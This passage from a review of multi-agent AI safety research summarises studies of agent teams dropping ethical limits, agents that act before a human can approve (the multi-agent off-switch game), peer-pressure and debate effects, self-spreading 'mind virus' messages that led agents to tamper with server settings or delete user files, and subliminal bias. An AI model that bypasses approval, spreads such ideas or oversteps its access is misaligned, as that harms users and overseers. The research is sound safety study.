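In news recommendation, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by about the same amount, so a team still scored roughly 0.142 lower than one of its members alone. But the improvement was larger than that gap, so a team of Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 (0.213 − 0.142).

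Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 more alignment training for work as an agent, since the company reported testing the model's safety in such work, especially in tasks involving email. This fits the consultancy's results, since the consultancy relies on email. But the sepsis team didn't use email and its gap also closed, so training specific to email can't be the whole explanation. The two models may also differ in ways unrelated to alignment training. The averages also hide a few proposals with very low ethics scores that Opus 4.5 teams still produced, on jobs about opening a car plant and influencing election sentiment.

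Results for other models varied. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 had lower ethics scores than single agents, most clearly when their prompts told them to ignore ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no such gap because it scored badly even when working alone. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, which put teams at a disadvantage on the business score. OpenAI didn't train its models on Claude's constitution, so a low score partly reflects differences between the two companies' rules. The lack of a gap is therefore not much reassurance about GPT teams.

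### How far the result goes

Shen and colleagues called an earlier version of the paper *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The current title has "can be" in place of "are", which fits the evidence better. The Opus 4.1 results are enough to establish their claim that, on some realistic tasks, a model follows its developer's rules when it works alone but not when it works in a team.

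The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. A team that sorts invoices may never face such a conflict. The business rubric also created some of the trade-off. It rewards proposals that solve the client's actual problem instead of switching to an easier or more ethical one, so a single agent that suggests an ethical alternative loses business points while gaining ethics points. The programming tasks avoid this problem, and with Opus 4.1 their gaps were about 0.15, compared with 0.48 for the business tasks.

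Another possible explanation for the consultancy results is that repeated revision pulls any proposal towards what the client asked for. A team works on its proposal through rounds of emails, while a single agent simulates a discussion and then writes its report. Researchers could test this explanation by having a single agent revise its own proposal as many times as the team does. If its ethics score fell just as far, the cause would be the revisions and not the other agents.

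A much smaller experiment, described in a forum post, had a different result for teams. Researchers simulated a plane crash on a desert island with ten human survivors and put either one robot or three, controlled by Claude Sonnet 4, in charge of keeping them alive. The lone agent took command. Nearly 70% of its actions were about leadership and coordination, and after a fight between two survivors it named a second-in-command and announced who would make which decisions. The agents in the team sent more messages, took smaller actions and often duplicated work. They sometimes left hard choices, such as who should get water first, to the survivors, but at other times they presented control as assistance or contradicted one another about who was alive.

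The researchers ran each version only three times and suspected that some of the differences came from their set-up. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 also narrated events to each agent from that agent's point of view, and inconsistent narration probably caused the confusion about who had died. The experiment can't establish a general pattern, but it suggests that whether a team behaves worse than a lone agent depends on the task. A lone agent looks better than a team when it refuses to help a predatory lender, but may look worse when it takes charge of ten adults without asking them.

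### Agents that would each wait for permission

In Shen's experiments, teams lost ethical limits through narrow instructions and poor communication. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a team can also become harder to control when every agent reasons correctly about what the others will do. They study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

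The starting point is a simple model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth the same to the agent and the person, but only the person knows how much. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits, a person who never makes mistakes will approve only the good action, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does better by waiting because it is uncertain and the person isn't.

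Real people make mistakes, so the model has them approve an action of value u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, a person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits exactly when

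|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects more than 0.5, it is confident enough to act without asking, and if it expects less than −0.5, it switches itself off.

With two agents, Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when the other one is switched off. Their definition for a group uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and if there is no equilibrium in which some agent would do worse by waiting. (They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.)

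In their example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign despite the manager's off switch, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign for good. With σ and β equal to 1, each agent expects that if only one campaign runs, its own would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and their total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Both agents want the firm to make money and disagree only about which campaign will do it. For each combination of choices, the table shows what Agent 1 expects, then what Agent 2 expects.

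| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 scraps its campaign, Agent 1 prefers asking (0.49) to launching (0.48), and Agent 2 has the same preference if Agent 1 scraps its campaign, so both agents are individually corrigible. But if Agent 2 launches, Agent 1 does better by launching (−0.10) than by asking (−0.18). If Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Both launching is the only equilibrium. Both asking is not an equilibrium because, if Agent 2 asks, Agent 1 gains slightly by launching (0.41 against 0.39).

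If Agent 2 launches and Agent 1 asks, the manager can choose to run Agent 2's campaign alone, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 therefore has to consider how much its own campaign adds to the total. This is the value of running both campaigns minus the value of running Agent 2's alone, or 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of Agent 1's and Agent 2's campaigns. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384, with a variance (σ²) of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The rule for a single agent sets the limit at 0.32 / 2 = 0.16. Agent 1 launches because 0.384 is well above that limit. The shared budget slightly lowered Agent 1's expected gain but greatly reduced the uncertainty that gave it a reason to ask.

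The problem disappears if the values of the two campaigns add up, because each agent's campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group. A small extra value from running both campaigns can break this guarantee. If the extra value is 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

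Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values, and call it the norm. That doesn't mean most pairs of agents would fail. Even on their own, the agents in the example were barely willing to ask, because their expectations were 0.48 and the limit was 0.5. If they had expected 0.1 from their own campaign and −0.1 from the other's, Agent 1's expected contribution would be 0.08, and it would ask even if Agent 2 launched. The manager in the example is also quite unreliable. If the manager knew the true profits and never made mistakes, asking would be at least as good as launching in every case.

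An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Agrawal and colleagues give each system a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the pair counts as incorrigible, although nothing prevents the two systems from waiting. The outcome depends on whether each system trusts the other to wait. If a system thinks the other will act with probability p, its expected payoff is 4 − p from acting and 6 − 4p from waiting, so it should act only if p is more than two thirds.

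These models leave out much of what real agents do. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs, although each knows what the other believes. Two real agents that disagreed about both campaigns might ask each other why. Agrawal and colleagues think communication could help agents agree to wait, but that agents might also misrepresent their intentions. The only earlier work they know of on corrigibility with several agents is *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which covers narrower cases, including a defending agent that faces an attacker. It works out what the defender must believe about the game and about human rationality to keep asking for supervision.

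The proof also assumes that agents calculate expected payoffs, and it doesn't show that language models do. Nothing in Shen's transcripts suggests that the agents were trying to act before a human could decide. If real agents did start to reason like the advertising agents, giving each one the full instructions wouldn't be enough, because both advertising agents know they are supposed to ask but have a reason not to.

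## How does one agent's output mislead the next?

When one agent sends a message to another, the software adds it to the text that the second agent's model reads, which also contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model can still treat another agent's guess as an established fact, as the clinic's second subagent did with the appointment times.

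Later agents can also count one early answer several times. Suppose the first agent to check an invoice calls it fraudulent, and the second, unsure, repeats that answer. The third agent then sees two matching answers, although only the first agent reached its own conclusion.

Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even when everyone reasons well. Imagine agents that each hold a private clue, which is right 70% of the time, and that announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two agree, the third should join them whatever its own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. The same goes for every agent after that, so the later clues never affect the result. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the third. (This assumes that an agent trusts its own clue when the evidence is tied.) The group settles on the wrong answer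 with probability

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%,

and adding more agents doesn't help. A majority vote among 21 agents that couldn't hear one another would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

### The order of speaking

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety of a multi-agent system depends mainly on its topology, meaning which agents see which other agents' output and in what order, rather than on the size or alignment of the models. The evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications, which cover every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

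Four copies of one model played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The four roles can speak in 24 orders. The researchers changed the order and kept the prompts and applications the same.

| Model | Parameters | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
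|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

With the larger Llama model, changing the order in which the agents spoke changed the number of approved applications by up to about 1,250. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. Refusals also rose by 23% when an earlier agent used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of a neutral description of the same data.

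Agents running on the small model agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. With the large models, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. The later agents were evidently following the first, because the order changed the approval rate by more than 20 points. Four copies of a model might well reach the same verdict on an application independently, but then the order wouldn't matter.

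Bajaj and colleagues conclude that scale makes these problems worse. Their figures support this for deference, but the effect of order was much smaller in the large models. Both results make sense if a large model's first verdict depends less on its role. Even if later agents copy that verdict every time, it then matters less which agent goes first.

The researchers also had the four agents decide separately and a judge combine their answers, which removes any effect of order. With the small model, the judge approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. This failure was also smaller with the 70-billion-parameter model, which approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

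The title's claim about alignment has even less support, because the experiments never varied alignment. They also don't show which order is safest, since a pipeline with a high approval rate may be too lenient and one with a low rate too strict. Some of Bajaj and colleagues' numbers are also inconsistent. Their main text gives a range of 14 points for a 70-billion-parameter model, but their detailed results give 21.7. The data still show that a developer who tests a pipeline in one order can't assume it will behave the same way in another.

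Shen and colleagues found that team structure made little difference to ethics scores, which is evidence against the broader claim. The results may differ because the agents in their consultancies exchanged emails over several rounds, so an agent that joined late could still object and get a reply, while each loan agent spoke only once. Shen and colleagues also varied who could email whom but not who spoke first, so speaking order might still matter in their teams.

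### Apparent agreement among peers

An agent may also change its answer because its peers all seem to agree. In *Not Just RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They chose 400 multiple-choice humanities questions that the model answered correctly and confidently on its own. They then showed it answers from three other models, all told to argue for the same wrong option, followed by a sentence saying that all three agreed.

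The model gave way to these answers on 76% of the questions when they appeared in the user's message, and on 98% when they appeared as its own earlier output or as a tool result. The difference matters because agent software often delivers one agent's work to another as a tool result.

The quality of the arguments mattered less than the claim of agreement. Deliberately weak, almost nonsensical arguments still worked on 30% of questions when placed in the user's message and on more than 90% in the other two formats. When the researchers presented the strong arguments as three anonymous perspectives, the model gave way on 36% of questions. Adding a sentence saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%.

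These rates call for some caution. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted the model as giving way when its internal activity was closer to its usual pattern for the wrong answer than for the right one. This measure is indirect, but the probability the model gave to the right answer also fell by an average of 0.76 in the main test. A bigger problem is that the prompt ended with the start of an answer, which forced the model to choose a letter immediately. In a version with four wrong peers, removing that ending lowered the rate from 80% to 68%, but it also made the measure less reliable. The model then counted as giving way on 8% of questions even when all four peers were right.

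Many researchers have blamed this weakness on alignment training, which may teach models to please people. To test that, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four aligned models with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. The table shows how often each gave way.

| Model | Base, user's message | Aligned, user's message | Base, own earlier output | Aligned, own earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
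| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

Each figure covers the questions that version of the model could already answer, so the two versions weren't tested on exactly the same questions. On questions both could answer, the base model gave way at least as often as the other version in 10 of 12 comparisons.

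Pretraining is therefore enough to produce the weakness, which isn't very surprising because a base model just continues text. After three statements that the answer is A, "A" is a likely next word whether or not it is true, so the weakness doesn't require a wish to please anyone. Alignment training seems to have helped Gemma a good deal and made Mistral worse. The comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the aligned models were also trained on written examples of good answers. All four models are small, so it can't show the effect of model size either.

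The researchers also looked for where in the network the right answer gets lost. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the peers' answers, then copied its internal activity from the run without them into the run with them, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, but copying at layer 18 or later, out of 32, restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The damage therefore happens in the middle layers, and further tests traced it to attention, the part of the network that draws information from earlier text.

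When one of the three peers argued for the right answer instead, the rate fell from 76% to 5% with the peers' answers in the user's message, from 98% to 25% with them in the model's own earlier output, and from 98% to 44% with them in a tool result. A peer that stated the right answer without arguing for it produced most of this reduction. Telling the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said cut the rate from 76% to 11% in the main test. But when the prompt asserted the wrong answer without mentioning any peers, the same instruction only cut the rate from 64% to 50%.

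A developer can't ensure that a dissenter is right. A wrong dissenter may do little harm, at least when the model already knows the answer. With one wrong peer among four, presented as the model's own earlier output, the model yielded on only 0.25% of questions. It's less clear how much a dissenter would help a model that doesn't know the answer. In Pappu and colleagues' Moon puzzle, the other agents only compromised with the lone expert.

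### When debate lowers accuracy

Developers sometimes deliberately have models read one another's answers. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed having several models debate to improve their reasoning and factual accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which Kumarappan and Mujoo cite, found that debate can instead lead models to abandon correct answers for wrong ones. The study attributed this to sycophancy learned from human feedback, but the results from the base models cast doubt on that explanation.

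Whether debate helps depends on how many answers change in each direction. If a share a of an agent's answers is right at the start, debate corrects a share r of its wrong answers, and the agent abandons a share w of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − aw.

If an agent is right 80% of the time and debate corrects half of its mistakes, its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. That gain disappears if the agent also abandons one in eight of its right answers. An agent that is right 50% of the time would have to abandon half of its right answers to cancel the gain from correcting half of its mistakes. Debate therefore becomes riskier as agents improve, unless they also get better at resisting bad arguments. This could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already did well, although their teams also had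 to spend computation on messages.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's rates can't be used for w, because every peer in their main test was always wrong. Independent peers would rarely all choose the same wrong answer, though copies of one model might.

### Ideas that agents pass on

The examples so far each concern a single question or decision, but an agent might also adopt a goal from another agent and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that prompt an agent to spread them once it has adopted them. In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers told one agent to hold a belief and spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted an agent as converted only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the belief.

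Two of the beliefs, about the welfare of whales and of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two favoured domination, one by a single country and the other by AI, and these harmful beliefs generally spread less well. The belief in AI domination spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both harmless and harmful beliefs spread poorly when the first agent could message only one colleague, because that colleague usually didn't pass the belief on.

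Conversion changed what the agents did. In one run, Haiku agents dropped their assignment and planned a project to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that had adopted AI domination often talked about converting or "purging" colleagues that hadn't. Truly harmful actions were rare. The most serious was an attempt, in one of 20 trials, to interfere with the settings of the server the agents ran on.

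The second experiment tested whether ideas could spread further. Agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, and the software erased each conversation afterward, leaving only the agents' files. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had written the idea into their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it in some other file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

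Many beliefs became milder as they passed from agent to agent. After several meetings, a message about American dominance had become a remark about relying on Linux servers. Instructions to perform a specific action were better preserved. Haiku never adopted an openly harmful ideology in these chains, but it did pass on an instruction to delete a user's files when the message described this as tidying up. A model that refuses openly harmful requests may therefore still accept harmful ones that are presented as routine.

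More capable models weren't always safer. In the chain experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely resistant and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku. The researchers had developed the messages using Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may look more resistant than they are. This matters less for the Sonnet result, because attempts failed to develop even a harmless message that would spread among Sonnet agents.

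The researchers stopped almost all transmission by adding a short paragraph to the agents' instructions that warned them about self-spreading ideas. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past it, and warned agents often persuaded the converted agent to remove the idea from its files. Agents also became more suspicious when told that they were on a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign of much success.

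They judge the threat real but currently limited. An effective message takes work to develop and may fail on other models. In many current teams, an attacker who controls one agent already has access to the machine that all of them share, so the attacker has little need to convert the other agents. That could change if companies give sensitive permissions to agents that outsiders can reach only through several others.

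A warning may work less well against more gradual influence. An agent can refuse a message that openly asks it to spread an idea, but a competitive game contains no such request. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents picked up antisocial traits from playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions during play made this worse. Reinforcing good tendencies that the model already had but its instructions didn't mention worked better.

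### Influence that nobody can read

Some influence may not be visible in the agents' messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection to a subject makes a model favour it. For example, a model might name a certain animal more often after reading text that never mentions animals. They biased one agent in a network of six and tested two arrangements of who could talk to whom. The bias weakened as it spread, but agents throughout the network still favoured the subject more than usual.

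To see whether this could cause real harm, the researchers tested the agents on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common falsehoods. They report, cautiously, that biasing one agent may make the others less truthful. A preference for an animal is also very different from a harmful goal. The version of *Thought Virus* listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the title with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the evidence better.

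The hidden associations behind such effects are also easy to mismeasure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examined links between animals and numbers inside language models. In Qwen, which splits numbers into several pieces, averaging over the pieces seemed to reveal a link, but the result only reflected how long the numbers were. The link disappeared when the researchers scored each number as a whole. This suggests that such effects may not carry over from one model family to another, though it doesn't refute the experiment with six agents.

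If hidden influence turns out to be common, the defences that work against open persuasion will be of little use, because neither a warned agent nor a person reading the traces would find anything suspicious in the messages. To detect the influence, a developer would have to compare how the agents behave before and after they talk to each other.

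## Does the number of agents change what the group does?

Copies of one model that try to agree can settle on a choice that none of them favoured at the start, even if no agent persuades the others or passes on a hidden bias. The group's choice can also depend on how many agents take part, so a developer who tests ten agents may not learn what a thousand will do.

### The naming game

In the naming game, two agents from a population meet, and each picks a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The software then draws another pair at random. Each agent can see its last few meetings, including both words and the points it won or lost. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a population, and they earn nothing extra if the whole population agrees.

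*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran this game with populations of 24 agents, using four different models. The agents in each population settled on a single word, whichever model they used. With Llama 3, this also happened with up to 200 agents and up to 26 possible words.

Some words won more often than others. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most picked A from the start, and A became the convention. But populations also developed preferences that their members didn't begin with. When the only options were Q and M, every model's first choices were split almost evenly, yet most games ended with everyone saying M.

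| Model | First choices that were M | Games ending in M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

The Llama results are far too lopsided to be luck. Claude's could be, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the options. When Llama 3 populations chose between F and J, F won only 24 of 40 games.

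The preference for M develops as agents build up memories. After one meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always keeps a letter that matched and drops one that didn't, which favours neither letter. By the third meeting, it has begun to favour M. An agent that has failed twice, first saying M to a partner who said Q and then Q to a partner who said M, picks M next 85% of the time. If agents treated the letters alike, swapping the letters in that history would make them pick Q 85% of the time, but they do so only 45% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, the average chance of picking M is now 56%. Agents therefore meet more partners who say M, have more success with M, and use it more.

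Post-training doesn't seem to be necessary for this. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the base version of Llama 3.1, using two random strings of characters. Its preference for one string rose from 51% at the first meeting to 63% at the second.

The last two columns of the table show how hard it was to change a convention. The researchers started each population in complete agreement, then had some agents use the other letter at every meeting, whatever their partners said. With Llama 3, one committed agent among 48 was enough to move everyone from Q to M. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q, which is hardly a minority. For comparison, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that supports a threshold of about 25%. (The Llama 3 figures aren't strictly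 comparable with the others, because those agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the population was twice as large.)

### From two agents to a million

Most experiments compare one agent with a group of a fixed size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) varied the group size but kept the game the same. The researchers used Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and 11 pairs of words, most of them socially loaded, such as "man" and "woman". Group sizes ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, where two of the researchers work.

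Running a million copies of a language model would be very expensive, so the researchers simulated the agents instead. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers showed the model each of these once and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to pick a word at random.

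In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut against Phi-4's ordinary written answers. The probabilities differed significantly for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce. Simulated and real populations also gave similar results in the three cases they compared.

Individual preference was the probability that an agent with an empty memory would pick a given word. Collective preference was the share of games that ended with everyone using that word. In populations of 24, the two could differ in three ways. Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" chose it even more reliably as a group. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" favoured "African" as a group. Populations of agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" mostly settled on "gay".

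The direction also varied between models. For "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

As populations grew, the winner became more predictable. With GPT-4o, "African" beat "White" in 59.9% of games with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and essentially all games with 1,000. The number of agents needed to make the result certain varied widely, from two for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

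A simple model shows how size can turn a slight lean into near certainty. Suppose that half the agents use each word, and that at each step one agent switches, towards the favoured word 51% of the time and away from it 49% of the time. The favoured word then takes over the whole population with probability

1 / (1 + (0.49/0.51)^(N/2)),

where N is the number of agents. That is about 55% for 10 agents, 88% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. In a small group, a few lucky steps can hand victory to either word. A large group needs so many steps to reach agreement that luck averages out and the lean decides the result.

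This doesn't explain how a group can reverse its members' preference. Llama populations did so with "straight" and "gay", but only when they had at least six agents. Flint and colleagues' account of the game suggests a reason. In a very small group, the first few choices often decide which word the group adopts, and agents make those choices with little or no memory. A larger group takes longer to agree, so the result depends more on how agents respond to a history that includes both words. That response can favour the word that agents didn't prefer at first.

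So the individual preference was measured for only one of an agent's 1,365 possible memories. Although the group reverses the agent's first choice, it follows tendencies that the same agent shows when given a history. The researchers predicted what populations would do by questioning a single model about invented histories, so Quadir goes too far in writing of such an outcome that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". A developer could question a model in the same way, though an ordinary test with an empty history would miss the effect.

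Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their paper's title to mean a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what the group chooses. They say explicitly that they don't mean a departure from human values or intentions, so a population that settles on "her" has done nothing wrong.

### Replacing meetings with averages

For very large populations, the researchers could calculate how the average state of the group changes without tracking individual meetings. Physicists call this a mean-field method. It first groups agents by memory, with x_k as the share of agents that have memory k. If agents meet at random, the chance that the first agent in a meeting has memory i and the second has memory j is x_i x_j. Let P_k(i, j) be the chance that the first agent leaves that meeting with memory k.

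Suppose 30% of agents have memory i, 20% have memory j, and half of the agents with memory i that meet one with memory j end up with memory k. This kind of meeting then contributes 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the flow into k. Adding up the contributions from every possible pair gives the total flow in. Agents with memory k also have meetings that update their memories, so the equation subtracts x_k:

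dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

(An agent whose memory looks the same after a meeting counts as leaving and returning.)

The population stops changing when the two flows balance for every memory. In nearly every case the researchers solved, all the agents ended up remembering the same single word. To find out whether such an agreement would last, they calculated whether a disturbance, in the form of a few agents with different memories, would grow or die out. For Llama with "White" and "African", the disturbance grows when everyone else says "White" and dies out when everyone else says "African", so only agreement on "African" lasts.

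With GPT-4o, agreement on either word would last, and which word wins depends on where the population starts. Every agent starts with an empty memory, and the equation ignores chance, so it always predicts the same winner. Real populations match this prediction reliably only when they are large enough that chance stops mattering. That size ranges from two agents to about 10,000. For GPT-4o with this pair of words, the prediction is already right in 98% of games with 100 agents.

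The method also helps explain why some populations never agreed. Large Llama populations kept using both "less" and "more". The calculation shows that agreement on either word is unstable in these populations, so they drift away from it.

### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game earn points for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed that incentive. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions, and asked it to choose one of the two to support. The agent had no memory and couldn't see its own earlier opinion. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats or dogs.

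To describe the state of the group, they used the number m, which is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that the next agent would choose A closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference, with positive values favouring A. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so a majority of size h for B would cancel its preference for A.

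Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found a similar S-shaped curve in a separate experiment. Their agents hardly changed under light peer pressure but shifted sharply at a threshold that varied by model.

An invented example shows how a group can get stuck. In it, β = 2 and h = 0.1, so agents slightly prefer A.

| Share of agents supporting A | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
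|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% |

When the group is evenly split, the next agent chooses A 60% of the time, so support for A tends to grow until it levels off at about 99%. If 35 of the 50 agents happen to start with B, only 30% support A. The next agent then chooses A just 23% of the time, so support for A falls further and levels off at about 3%. About 48 agents end up supporting B, which they would have rejected from an even start. The dividing line is at about 40% support for A. Chance can move a group across that line, but this becomes very unlikely once nearly everyone agrees.

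There are two stable states only if agents follow the majority strongly enough and their own preference is weak enough. Specifically, β must be greater than 1, and h, ignoring its sign, must be smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h were 0.3, the group would eventually return to A from any starting point.

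De Marzo and colleagues found that, in real models, a group's starting majority could determine the outcome for some pairs of opinions but not for others. From an even split, agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of them began with the second opinion, nearly every run ended with it. Agents running on the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels. More than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the less favoured opinion, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started groups with a large majority on the less favoured side, the formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it moved to the favoured one.

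Larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more strongly, and De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve. The evidence is thin because they compared two sizes in each of three families and found a pronounced difference only in Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the larger model also had slightly stronger preferences of its own, which make a group less likely to get stuck.

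The number of agents mattered too. The researchers repeated some measurements with groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed level or rose slightly, while their own preferences tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore get stuck more easily. But Flint and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that could see everyone's choices stopped reaching agreement beyond a certain group size. *LLM consensus*, a set of slides covering this research, links that limit to how well a model understands language.

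### How a few agents can tip a group

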